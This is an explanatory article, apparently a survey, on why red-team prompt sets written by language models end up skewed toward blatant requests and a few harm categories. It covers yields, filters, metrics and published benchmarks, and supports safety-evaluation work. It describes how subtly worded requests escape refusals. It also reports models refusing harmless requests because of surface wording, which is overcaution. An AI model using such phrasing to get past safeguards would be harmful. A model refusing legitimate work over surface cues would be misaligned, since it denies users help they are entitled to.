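# Harm-category drift in red-team prompts written by language models

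## What are synthetic red-team prompts, and what does it mean for them to drift?

A red-team prompt is a request written to find out whether an AI model will help with something it should refuse. The term comes from military and security exercises, where a red team plays the attacker. Developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, collect thousands of these prompts and now have language models write many of them. A prompt written by a model is called synthetic. A collection of red-team prompts, for training or testing, is a harmful-prompt set. The model that writes the prompts is the generator, and the model that receives them is the target model.

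Synthetic red-team sets often contain too many blatant requests, which are easy to write, and too few requests involving subtle harms or harms that take specialist knowledge to describe. Researchers have no standard name for this problem and write of category imbalance, mode collapse, poor coverage or over-reliance on trigger words. "Drift" covers all of these, provided one can say what the set has drifted from, and that reference point is hard to define.

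### Why developers need so many harmful requests

The simplest use of synthetic red-team prompts is refusal training. A developer pairs many harmful requests with the answers the target model should give, and trains the model on these pairs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that every safety prompt at OpenAI belongs to a category, and that each category has a written specification of what counts as a safe answer. If a category has few prompts, the model gets little training on that category's specification.

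Developers also train safety classifiers, separate models that read a request before the target model does and can block it. These need a lot of text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI on one such classifier, describes a corpus of 1,259,451 harmful and harmless records. A classifier needs harmless examples to learn the boundary between the two. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers found that synthetic examples of permitted requests significantly improved their classifiers.

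Testers also have to keep writing new prompts to get meaningful scores, because existing tests become less useful over time. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) report in *SSP-Bench* that average scores on widely used safety tests have reached 99% or more in one framework and 97.5% in another, which leaves little room to tell models apart. The prompts are also public, so they may be in newer models' training data.

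People used to write red-team prompts themselves. In the best-documented effort, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's models misbehave in conversation, producing 38,961 attacks. Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a batch of five conversations, and the researchers call the method expensive and possibly slow at scale.

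It also produced a lopsided set, so uneven coverage is not unique to prompts written by models. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Some of them wrote many variations on one template (ask for an insulting term for some group, starting with some letter), since the pay rewarded speed. When reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, discrimination, hate speech and violence were the most common tags, while child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python.

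Earlier the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind and New York University, had proposed using a language model to write the test questions. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a generator writes the questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. They got half a million distinct questions from a single one-line prompt. They acknowledged that a biased generator will favour some topics and groups over others. To compensate, they generated hundreds of thousands of questions, hoping that the rare ones would turn up too.

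Synthetic data was attractive for ethical reasons as well as for its cost. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of work on harmful content, points out that synthetic data reduces reliance on real harmful text, which is ethically awkward to collect and handle.

### From a list of harms to a finished set

The pipeline has become more elaborate since then. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes most of the steps in building the training data for a moderation tool at the Allen Institute for AI.

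They started with 13 subcategories of harm under the four headings of privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. Within the subcategories, they wrote narrower topics by hand, such as body shaming. A list like this, used as the starting point for generating prompts, is called a seed taxonomy. They then gave GPT-4 one topic at a time, with a definition of its subcategory, and asked for three varied, specific and realistic requests. A program removed requests that shared too much wording with another.

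Several models wrote matching answers to the remaining prompts, some refusing and some complying. GPT-4 then took on a new role as the judge, the model that decides whether a prompt or a response is harmful. The team re-sorted answers whose labels did not match the intended ones, and had people label 500 items as a check. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 92% of the labels for harmful prompts and 95% for refusals, but on only 82% for harmful responses. The team ended up with 6,062 plainly worded harmful prompts with matched answers and another 10,451 without.

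Other teams change the order of the steps or the starting point. Deniz and colleagues start from a database of documented AI incidents, check each candidate for scope, correct labelling and quality, and remove near-duplicates only when they assemble the final test.

Prompts drop out all along the way, and they need not drop out evenly. Suppose a developer requests *q* prompts in some category, and a fraction *y* of them makes it into the set: the generator writes them, they are on topic, and the filters keep them. That fraction is the category's yield. The share of category *i* in the finished set is then

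*sᵢ* = *qᵢyᵢ* / Σⱼ *qⱼyⱼ*

Differences in yield between categories change the mix of a prompt set, while low yield by itself only costs money. Suppose a developer requests 1,000 prompts on hate speech and 1,000 on market manipulation. If the yields are 0.9 and 0.3, the set ends up with 900 of one and 300 of the other, so a planned even split becomes three quarters hate speech and one quarter market manipulation. If both yields were 0.3, the set would be small but still evenly split.

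The choice of generator affects yield, because a model may refuse to write the request. Most outside researchers can easily get access to a safety-trained generator, meaning a model, such as GPT-4, that has itself learned to refuse harmful requests. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write harmful requests, but they used other models for one group of harmful answers because, they say, GPT-4 tended to refuse. A helpful-only model is one that its developer trained to follow instructions without training it to refuse, and developers seldom let outsiders use one. An uncensored model was trained to refuse, but someone, usually a third party, later removed the effect of that training. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), uncensored models rewrote 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, and OpenAI's moderation system still flagged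 184 of the rewrites, a yield of 92%, though rewriting an existing post is easier than inventing a request. Perez and colleagues instead used a plain pretrained model, which had learned neither to follow instructions nor to refuse.

### Category drift and explicitness drift

Category drift is a difference between the mix of harm categories a developer intended for a prompt set and the mix the set ends up with. A set can be uneven without having drifted. For *The Safety Operator* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, a safety-trained generator, wrote 200 pairs of prompts, each a harmful request with a harmless twin. Fraud and deception make up 23% of the pairs and self-harm 3%. Its instructions specified six pairs on self-harm (3%) and 28 on violence and physical harm (14%), and the set matches both shares. The small share of self-harm prompts therefore reflects the instructions, not drift.

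Explicitness drift is a shift, within a harm category, toward requests that state their harmful purpose openly. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) includes, under economic harm, a request for a way to run a fake-invoice scheme against a company's accounts department. Someone planning the same fraud could instead ask at what invoice amount companies usually require a second signature, a question bookkeepers also have every reason to ask. Both requests belong in the same category, but only the first reveals its purpose, through a word like "fake".

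So counting requests by category cannot detect explicitness drift. A developer could collect 100 requests in each of 11 categories and have a balanced set in which every request is as open as the fake-invoice request. A set could also have a sensible mix of open and veiled requests but a serious category problem because all of them are about fraud.

Yuan and colleagues sort prompts by how openly they express harmful intent, judging only the prompt itself. A request is benign if it is clearly harmless, malicious if it states or strongly implies harmful intent, and dual-use if it could be either. The second-signature question would probably count as benign or dual-use, which shows how hard such prompts are to label. They admit that intent is partly subjective and that their grader leans toward labelling prompts malicious.

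Wording can determine whether a target model answers a request or refuses it. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a technical request that sought exactly the same information. The model fully answered the neutral version and refused the one that sounded slightly more malicious. This is a single example chosen to make their case, but it shows that o3 would have passed a test made up only of blatant prompts, despite answering the neutral version.

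*HaloGuard 1.0* makes the broader complaint that freely generated prompts tend to be "lexically clean and stylistically uniform" and so differ from what real users type. Its developers designed their product to address that weakness, so they have an interest in the claim. Sometimes the remedy is to add more explicit prompts. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose training data consisted mostly of statements, while the prompts in another Polish collection were blunt commands. To fill the gap, its developers had a model write harmful requests as blunt commands, and 1,294 of these ended up in a training set of 26,248 texts.

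### Harms that only a specialist would notice

Some requests are hard to write because they involve domain-specific harms, which only someone with specialist knowledge would recognise or think to ask about. For example, most readers will see a question about how long a trader may leave a large order standing before cancelling it as a dull point of procedure, but a market-surveillance officer may see spoofing, the practice of moving a price by placing orders one intends to cancel.

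A request can be subtle without being specialist, or specialist without being subtle. The second-signature question is subtle but needs no training to understand, and a chemist could ask openly for something terrible in terms a layman cannot follow. But in some fields the two go together. According to Yuan and colleagues, most high-risk biology questions are dual-use.

Judging the results also takes expertise. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some of their crowdworkers had asked about weapons and drug synthesis, and they could not tell whether those workers knew enough to distinguish a dangerous answer from nonsense. A model acting as judge may also lack this expertise. If it fails to detect the harm in a specialist request, it will filter the request out as harmless, and the category's yield will fall even though the generator wrote a suitable prompt.

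### Drift from what?

Category drift is measured against a reference distribution, which sets the share of prompts each category should have. The simplest reference gives every category an equal share. For the core of a test of how models refuse, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, took ten prompts from each of 14 categories. They added 60 prompts from real chat logs, capping each category so that common harms would not crowd out the rest. Equal shares make sense for comparing a model's behaviour across categories, but they depend on how the categories were drawn up. The taxonomy in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* has 55 subcategories, including adult-themed humor and terrorism and extremism. Equal shares would give these two the same number of prompts, which probably no developer wants.

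Real user traffic is an alternative to synthetic prompts. Yuan and colleagues evaluated models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, of which 67.13% concerned illicit conduct, 13.65% hate, 9.81% sensitive information and 9.41% erotic content. The prompts were selected, some are benign, and the mix would differ on another service, but published data on what people actually type is rare.

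The 200 pairs from *The Safety Operator* are a good test case. Six of their ten categories (fraud, cybercrime, physical harm and weapons, financial crime, drugs and chemicals, other illegal acts) fit roughly under OpenAI's illicit heading.

| Heading | Share of the 200 pairs | Equal shares over the ten categories | ChatGPT sample of Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit conduct | 77% | 60% | 67% |
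| Hate and harassment | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| Erotic or adult content | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Sensitive information, privacy | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Self-harm | 3% | 10% | no such heading |

The set looks badly unbalanced if each of its ten categories should have an equal 10% share, because fraud has more than twice that share and self-harm has less than a third of it. The set is fairly close to the ChatGPT sample, with illicit conduct ten points higher and privacy and hate each about six points lower. The equal-share figures also depend on how the categories are divided. Illicit conduct gets 60% because six of the ten categories describe it, but it would get 25% if the shares were split equally among OpenAI's four headings.

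Traffic is also a flawed reference, because the worst requests may be among the rarest. A severity-weighted reference corrects for this by giving each category a share in proportion to the damage its requests could do. Yuan and colleagues grade harmful responses from negligible to high by combining how bad the harm would be with how likely it is, and a developer could grade categories in the same way. To turn those four grades into shares, the developer would still have to decide how many prompts about insults should count as much as one about poison, and two careful people will decide differently. If deaths count for most, the 200 pairs have too much fraud and probably too little on drugs, chemicals and self-harm.

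The last candidate is a written policy, in which the developer lists what the model or classifier must catch and requires prompts for every item. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides 46 policies into 2,940 subcategories and uses them both to plan generation and to check coverage. Anyone can check a set against such a policy and trace any gap to a particular rule, but this cannot reveal harms that the policy's writers never thought of. A detailed policy is also hard to cover. With one subcategory to each pair, the 200 pairs could cover at most 200 of the 2,940, or just under 7%, however well the generator followed its instructions.

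## Why does a generator write some harms and not others?

A developer who asks for equal numbers of prompts in every category can still end up with a lopsided set, for four reasons. The generator may refuse to write about some harms. It may dilute the request and write something harmless. It may fall back on stock examples that anyone could name without knowing the field. Finally, a filter may discard a good prompt because its harm is not obvious enough.

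Refusal gets most of the attention, probably because a missing prompt is easier to notice than a diluted or clichéd one, which looks like a success.

### How unequal losses change a set

A category's yield has two parts: *g*, the fraction of requests for which the generator writes a prompt at all, and *k*, the fraction of those prompts that the filters keep. With the yield split in this way, the final share of category *i* is

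*sᵢ* = *qᵢgᵢkᵢ* / Σⱼ *qⱼgⱼkⱼ*

Refusals lower *g*, and strict filters lower *k*. Dilution and stock examples also lower *k* if a filter removes the resulting harmless prompts and duplicates. Otherwise, those prompts stay in the set and the counts look normal. Because *g* and *k* multiply, a category can lose most of its prompts even when neither step removes an alarming share. If a generator writes 60% of the prompts a developer requests and a filter keeps half of those, only 30% of the requested number remain.

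Take an invented example in which a developer requests 200 prompts in each of five categories.

| Category | Combined yield (*g* × *k*) | Prompts left | Final share | Requests needed for 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 180 | 33% | about 220 |
| B | 0.8 | 160 | 30% | 250 |
| C | 0.6 | 120 | 22% | about 330 |
| D | 0.3 | 60 | 11% | about 670 |
| E | 0.1 | 20 | 4% | 2,000 |

Each category should have had 20% of the set. The developer can restore equal shares by repeating the requests until every category has 200 prompts, but this takes about 3,470 requests instead of 1,000, and more than half of them go to category E. It also fails if a category's yield is zero.

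The same arithmetic applies to blatant and subtle prompts within one category. In a second invented example, a developer requests 100 of each, and the generator writes 90 blatant prompts and 60 subtle ones. The judge then keeps 95% of the blatant prompts, about 86, and 40% of the subtle ones, which is 24. Subtle prompts were half of the requests but are only 22% of the prompts kept. They would have been 40% if the judge had kept everything, so most of the drop in this example comes from the judge's filtering.

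Repeating the requests does not raise the share of subtle prompts. Suppose the developer wants 200 prompts in this category and keeps requesting blatant and subtle ones in equal numbers until the quota is full. The category will reach its target count with about 156 blatant prompts and 44 subtle ones, so the subtle share will still be 22%. To get 100 of each, the developer would have to request about 117 blatant prompts and 417 subtle ones, and would first have to label every prompt by explicitness as well as by category.

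### Refusals that vary by category

The clearest figures on uneven refusal are from older models. *ToxiLab* (2024) compares how well open models, whose weights anyone can download, write toxic text for training content classifiers. The models wrote hostile statements rather than requests to an assistant, but a safety-trained generator has similar reasons to refuse either. For hate speech and attacks on public figures, *ToxiLab* gives each model's percentage of valid samples as a rough lower or upper bound.

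| Generator | Political text | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | at least 65% | at most 10% |
| LLaMA-13B | at least 85% | at most 10% |
| Vicuna-13B | at least 70% | at least 85% |
| Mistral-7B | at least 85% | at least 85% |
| Falcon-7B | at least 60% | at most 30% |
| Bloom-7B | at least 60% | at most 10% |
| Gemma-7B | at least 50% | refused |

With equal numbers of requests for each harm category, hate speech would have made up at most 11% of LLaMA-13B's valid samples, while Vicuna's would have been split almost evenly. How far the mix of harms drifts from the plan can therefore depend heavily on the generator.

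*ToxiLab* reports that safety training made models such as Gemma and Bloom refuse frequently, which left their sets incomplete. The percentages of valid samples only partly support this explanation, because a garbled or off-topic answer lowers them as much as a refusal does. Only Gemma's entry for hate speech explicitly records refusal.

Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023) found a similar ambiguity in *The Parrot Dilemma*, where they had GPT-4 and Llama-2 write extra training examples for ten text-classification tasks. Llama-2 produced none for detecting offensive language in Danish. That was the only task not in English, so the model may have refused or may just have been bad at Danish. The developer loses the whole category either way, but the remedy depends on the cause.

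*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary experiments. This is an overall rate, so it doesn't show which harms were left out.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and two recent projects got full sets from safety-trained generators. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every pair in *The Safety Operator*, including those on weapons and self-harm. The five generators used for a Japanese test of medical ethics, described below, wrote all 3,350 questions the researchers wanted. These totals do not show how many attempts each project needed, and questions about medical ethics are milder requests than hate speech. Still, the two projects suggest that a developer today cannot assume refusal is the main source of drift.

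### Prompts that come back harmless

A generator can also comply with a request but soften the content. *What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025) measured this separately from refusal. The researchers collected 23,347 sentences from the web containing slurs and other expressions of varying offensiveness, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each one three times with no instructions about tone. The model refused 232 times out of 70,041, so counting only refusals would give a yield of 99.7%.

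Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases as polite, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing which were paraphrases. Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo after paraphrasing, and 51.6% had dropped two levels to informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 37.9% stayed derogatory and 58.9% became informal or polite.

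The model softened the text, most of all the taboo sentences, which fell by 1.7 steps on average. Noise in the ratings could account for some of this, since sentences at the top of a scale can only move down. But noise should also push sentences at the bottom up, and polite sentences rose by only 0.16 steps on average, with 87.1% staying polite.

We can only infer how far this applies to red-team prompts, because rewriting a sentence is a different task from inventing a harmful request. Offensive wording also differs from harmful purpose, since a paraphrase can remove a slur but keep a threat. If generators do treat harmful requests in the same way, the largest losses will be in the most severe categories.

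There is some direct evidence that generators dilute what they write. In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write questions that no assistant should answer, and found that some were not inherently risky. One was about how to scare someone, which an adult might ask before playing a game with a child. In *ToxiLab*, a model attempting an insult wrote "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite," even after further training on toxic text.

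The effect of dilution on a prompt set depends on the judge. A good judge removes the harmless prompts, which shrinks the category, but a poor one keeps them labeled "harmful", and a classifier trained on them may learn to block ordinary questions. Ferrara and colleagues also had six small open models rate the sentences, and the models agreed with the experts on only 35% to 52% of them. Several models tended to rate a paraphrase as highly as its original, so as judges they would have missed much of the softening.

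### The pull of stock examples

Many different requests would satisfy an instruction to write "a harmful question about fraud", but a language model tends to produce the same few. Researchers call this mode collapse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes it to typicality bias, in which the people who rate answers during training systematically prefer familiar text to unusual text, and the model learns to produce it.

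*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) collects some of the evidence. Particular models keep naming their fictional characters Elara or Elias. One study it summarises tested models after alignment training on TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common falsehoods. For between 40% and 79% of the questions, all the answers to a question meant the same thing. That may be fine for factual questions, but it is a serious fault in a generator meant to produce varied harms. The same study found that training on example answers preserved variety and that later training on preferences reduced it.

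None of this work measured harmful prompts, so the step from familiar examples to blatant ones is an inference, though a plausible one. The best-known examples of fraud or hacking come from news reports and safety policies, which describe the harm openly because it is their subject. The second-signature question occurs only to someone who knows how companies approve payments.

People who build these sets describe repetitive output. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 typically wrote "a series of comparable questions" for each type of harm, and sometimes wrote a template with a blank for an ethnic group. They filled the blanks with names, races, religions, genders and organisations, which adds prompts but no new kinds of harm. In *ToxiLab*, Mistral and Vicuna had the highest success rates of the open models but still often produced repetitive or formulaic text. Duplicates also remain in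 published sets. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of the items in AdvBench, a common source of harmful test requests, are near-identical.

Category drift can also occur because a generator has fewer distinct examples for some harms than for others. If it can produce only five different questions about market manipulation but fifty about insults, it will start repeating itself sooner on market manipulation. When the developer removes duplicates, that category loses more prompts, and its low yield looks like reluctance even though the cause is a lack of examples.

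A generator may leave out a harm because it never learned about it, or because it learned about it but seldom writes about it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers at once with a probability for each, so that less typical ones appear. This might recover harms in the second group, but it cannot supply those in the first.

### Filters that keep what is obviously harmful

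*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Japanese-language test of medical ethics whose method shows how much a filter can remove from a generator's output. It is based on 67 Japan Medical Association guidelines, on matters such as informed consent, end-of-life care and conflicts of interest. Five generators, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, each wrote ten questions that would violate each guideline, for a total of 3,350.

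Liu and colleagues checked that the questions were harmful by giving them to five other models from the same families. They kept the 1,935 questions (58%) that at least two of the five models refused to answer. A program identified refusals by searching for Japanese phrases equivalent to "I am sorry" or "I cannot answer". The researchers then expanded the remaining questions into longer conversations for the test.

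Some of the 1,415 discarded questions were probably harmless, and the filter was right to remove them. But the rule cannot distinguish a harmless question from a harmful one that the models failed to recognise, because the models answer both. If four of the five models answer a question they should have refused, the rule deletes it, even though it would be among the most valuable in the test. Medical professionals reviewed a sample of the finished conversations, but those all came from questions that had passed the filter, so the reviewers could not restore any that were wrongly discarded.

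The keyword search adds a further bias against borderline questions. A model may give a cautious partial answer to such a question, or explain the ethical problem without apologising. The program would count either response as an answer, so borderline questions are less likely to get the two refusals they need.

The rule favours blatant questions if they draw more refusals, and there is good reason to think they do. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, a change of wording alone made o3 refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that safety training teaches models to refuse in response to certain linguistic cues. Some of these cues are harmless in themselves, so the models also refuse innocent requests. A filter that relies on refusals therefore selects partly for wording.

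The effect could be strong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each model refuses a blatant question with probability 0.8 and a subtle one with probability 0.2, independently of the other models. A rule that requires refusals from at least two of five models would then keep about 99% of the blatant questions and 26% of the subtle ones.

Stricter filtering rules can favor blatant prompts even more. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier set by Wei and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 for 20 harmful prompts 25 times. They removed duplicates and then every prompt that either GPT-4 or Claude answered, leaving 317 of the 500. With the same invented probabilities, requiring two models to refuse a prompt would keep 64% of the blatant prompts and only 4% of the subtle ones. The ratio of blatant to subtle survivors rises from about 4 to 1 under the Japanese rule to 16 to 1. Real models tend to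 refuse the same things, which weakens the effect. If they always agreed, both rules would keep 80% of the blatant prompts and 20% of the subtle ones.

Liu and colleagues tested whether their filter gave models from the five families used in filtering an advantage on the finished test. Claude and GPT models averaged 8.81 and 8.75 out of 10 for safety, while Gemini and DeepSeek models averaged 5.66 and 5.62, below the 6.17 average of three models from unrelated families. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but they acknowledge that with only three models for comparison, the test could easily have missed a real one. They did not test whether the filter favored blatant questions, which would require comparing the wording of the 1,935 kept questions with that of the 1,415 discarded ones. The loss of 42% of the questions was measured, but the tilt toward blatant ones is still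 an inference.

Some generators write obvious harms because developers ask for them. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) told GPT-4 and Gemini to write requests that would "plausibly trigger refusal", 100 for each category. *The Safety Operator* required every harmful prompt to be a "direct hazardous request" and used ambiguous or educational phrasing for the harmless counterparts. Both choices were sensible, since researchers who study refusal need prompts that cause it. Because the developers chose to make the harm obvious, it does not count as drift. But anyone who reuses such a set for general safety training also gets its focus on obvious harm, and in the set from *The Safety Operator*, ambiguous wording usually means that a request is harmless.

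People can also skew a set by hand. When Wang and colleagues found questions that were not clearly risky, like the one about scaring someone, they added a specific risky scenario or dropped the question. They wanted every question to deserve a refusal or a rebuttal, because such responses are easy to grade, and they accepted a "potentially biased risky question distribution" as a result.

### Can refusal explain blatant prompts?

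The usual explanation for poor synthetic sets is that safety-trained generators refuse to write harmful requests. Refusal explains missing categories well, and the *ToxiLab* figures on hate speech are what we would expect from it. It explains much less well why the prompts that generators do write are so blatant. Refusal should remove blatant requests too, and should remove them first if models react to the cues that Xue and colleagues describe, which would leave an unusually subtle set.

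The generator may agree or refuse in response to the developer's instruction, which names a category such as hate speech, before it writes any prompts. Refusal would then remove prompts by category without changing the balance of blatant and subtle prompts within each one. It could therefore explain category drift, but not explicitness drift.

Refusal could also produce blatant sets. A developer who wants subtle prompts has to ask for harmful requests that look innocent. This may resemble a request for help in getting past safeguards, so the generator might refuse it more often than a plain instruction. The second invented example assumed such a gap, with 90 blatant prompts written for every 60 subtle ones. None of the studies above compared refusal rates for the two instructions, so both the size and the direction of the gap are guesses.

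The limited evidence points toward ability and familiarity. In *ToxiLab*, GPT-4 wrote more diverse and nuanced text than Mistral and Vicuna, even though it is safety-trained and they were the most willing of the open models. If refusal were the main cause of blunt, formulaic text, the most willing generators should have written the most nuanced text. However, GPT-4 was also the stronger model in general, which may be the whole explanation, and *ToxiLab* reports the nuance comparison as a judgement, without a score.

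Further training on toxic text made the open models' output more varied and more subtle. That training both weakens a model's tendency to refuse and shows it thousands of realistic examples, so either effect could explain the improvement. To separate them, researchers would need a generator that does not refuse and has not been trained on such examples, though it might still fall back on well-known cases.

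## How is drift measured, and how large is it in published datasets?

To measure category drift, a developer labels every prompt in the finished set using one fixed taxonomy, then compares each category's share with its share in the reference distribution. Because this method only counts prompts, the developer also has to examine the prompts within each category to detect explicitness drift or to find out whether 100 prompts on fraud all reword the same idea.

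### Putting every prompt on one scale

Most published datasets come with category labels, but the labels rarely match across datasets. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) compared safety data across languages and found at least ten non-equivalent labelling schemes, ranging from a yes-or-no label for offensiveness to a hierarchy of twelve hazards. The paper defined six categories of its own and assigned an existing label to one of them only if the label's published definition fitted, regardless of its name. It also recorded every decision. Without such a record, readers cannot tell whether two datasets contain different prompts or just label them differently.

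Some prompts fit two categories. For example, a request about taking out a loan in a stranger's name involves both fraud and a breach of privacy. The developer can count it as half a prompt in each category or file it under the main harm, but has to apply the same rule to the whole set.

### Entropy, effective categories and divergence

Let *sᵢ* be the share of category *i* in the finished set and *rᵢ* its share in the reference. Entropy measures how evenly the prompts are spread:

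*H* = −Σᵢ *sᵢ* ln *sᵢ*

The entropy, *H*, is zero if all prompts are in one category and reaches its maximum, ln *K*, if *K* categories have equal shares. The effective number of categories, exp(*H*), is easier to interpret. It is the number of equally filled categories that would have the same entropy.

Entropy ignores the reference. Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the two distributions directly:

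*D*(*s*‖*r*) = Σᵢ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*rᵢ*)

It is zero if the set matches the reference exactly and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

In the earlier invented example, uneven yields left the five categories with 33.3%, 29.6%, 22.2%, 11.1% and 3.7% of the prompts. Their entropy is 1.43 nats, so the set has about 4.17 effective categories out of 5. Its divergence from equal shares is ln 5 − 1.43, or 0.18 nats. When the reference is equal shares, the divergence is the logarithm of 5/4.17, so the two indices contain the same information.

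The smallest category in this set has lost 90% of its prompts, although the set's score of 4.17 out of 5 suggests only a mild problem. The table compares this set with two other invented sets.

| Shares of the five categories | Effective categories | *D*(*s*‖*r*), equal shares as reference | *D*(*r*‖*s*), the same with the roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3%, 29.6%, 22.2%, 11.1%, 3.7% | 4.17 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
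| 46.8%, then 13.3% in each of the other four | 4.17 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 25% in each of four, none in the fifth | 4.00 | 0.22 | infinite |

The set in the second row has one heavily overrepresented category and no severely underrepresented one, yet it gets the same score as the first. The set in the third row is missing a whole category and scores only slightly worse. Swapping the set and the reference in the formula gives more weight to scarce categories, so the first two sets get different scores. But the swapped score is infinite for any set with an empty category, so it cannot rank such sets.

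When the reference gives every category an equal share, swapping two categories' shares in the dataset doesn't change any of these numbers, so a set with too few insult prompts gets the same score as one with equally few weapons prompts.

Divergence also measures how much the choice of reference matters. With self-harm excluded, the 200 pairs from *The Safety Operator* diverge by under 0.05 nats from OpenAI's ChatGPT sample, but by about 0.66 nats from an equal split across the same four headings.

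Small sets also look uneven by chance. If *n* prompts are drawn at random from the reference distribution over *K* categories, the expected divergence is roughly (*K* − 1)/(2*n*). For the 540 prompts in the five-category example, this is less than 0.004 nats, so chance cannot explain the observed 0.18. For 200 prompts in 44 categories, it is about 0.11, so a measured divergence of that size would not be evidence of drift. Anyone who publishes an index should also publish the counts, because readers need them to calculate other indices.

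### Looking inside a category

A simple measure of explicitness is the share of a category's prompts that state or strongly imply a harmful purpose. Yuan and colleagues' three labels (benign, dual-use and malicious) would work for this. In the earlier invented example of blatant and subtle prompts, the planned share was 50% and the actual share was 78%.

Tools that score offensive language are a poor substitute for measuring harm. In *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023) scored models' answers to harmful questions for harmlessness and for hateful, abusive or profane language, and found a correlation of only about −0.1 between the two scores. They scored answers rather than prompts, but a polite prompt can also be dangerous.

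Entropy can also include the topics within categories. If *Hᵢ* is the entropy of the topics inside category *i*, the entropy over all topics is *H* + Σᵢ *sᵢHᵢ*. Suppose two prompt sets each have five equal categories. In the first set, the prompts in each category are spread evenly over 20 topics. In the second, 90% of the prompts in each category are on one topic and 10% are on another. Both sets have five effective categories, but the first has 100 effective topics and the second has about seven.

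The topics can come from a finer taxonomy, such as that of *HarmProfile* (2026), which divides each harm category into subcategories. They can also come from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program can then group prompts with similar embeddings into topics, or count how many prompts have a near-copy.

Researchers often just plot the embeddings. In such a plot, *SoSBench* (2025), a set of harmful requests from six scientific fields, covers a much broader area than AdvBench and StrongREJECT, two widely used general sets. This is good evidence that the general sets miss whole regions of specialist harm, but it doesn't reliably show how much they miss, because the plotting method, t-SNE, reduces hundreds of dimensions to two and does not preserve distances between far-apart groups.

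*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) used embeddings to sort the prompts of several sets into six harm groups. The groups had a silhouette score of 0.472, where 0 means arbitrary grouping and 1 means perfect separation, so harm categories are real clusters with blurred edges. The sets also emphasized different harms, with one from the company GretelAI concentrating on privacy and WildGuardMix, the data behind *WILDGUARD*, on self-harm.

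### Ten earlier datasets on 44 categories

The broadest measurement of category balance comes from Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests. They collected the categories of ten earlier datasets, split up vague ones such as "illegal activities", and had GPT-4 assign each existing prompt to a category. Four of the researchers read the prompts that fitted nowhere and added or divided categories, repeating the process until they all agreed the list needed no more changes. They ended up with 44 categories and 3,656 classified prompts.

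An even spread would have put about 83 prompts in each category. System intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes had far more, while self-harm, animal-related crimes and violations of personal data had far fewer. The pool contained about three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm.

Strictly speaking, this is imbalance, not drift. Xie and colleagues compared the pool with an equal split across the categories of a taxonomy that did not exist when the developers planned their datasets. Some developers may have got the mix they wanted. Three fraud prompts for every self-harm prompt might be close to what users send.

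Language models are not the only source of these gaps. People wrote HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, and ToxicChat comes from real users' conversations with an AI system. Models wrote AdvBench, HarmfulQ and MaliciousInstruct. The other datasets mix the two. Do-Not-Answer, for instance, contains questions that GPT-4 wrote and people then edited and filtered. (The paper refers to ten datasets but cites eleven works.) The published totals pool all of these, so they do not show whether the human sets were more or less even than the synthetic ones. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers never asked for malicious code, which is better evidence that people leave gaps too.

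Imbalance distorts test results because models treat the categories differently. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models and found that they complied, on average, with only about 9% to 11% of requests involving harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but that most readily gave legal advice. The same model will therefore look safer on a test of mostly harassment requests than on one of mostly legal questions.

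To build a balanced test, nine researchers took about five categories each and collected ten prompts per category. They reused or adapted prompts from the pool where they could. Many categories had too few prompts left after quality checks and removing duplicates, so they wrote new ones, sometimes with help from search engines or AI. Only 26 of the final 440 prompts are identical to earlier ones.

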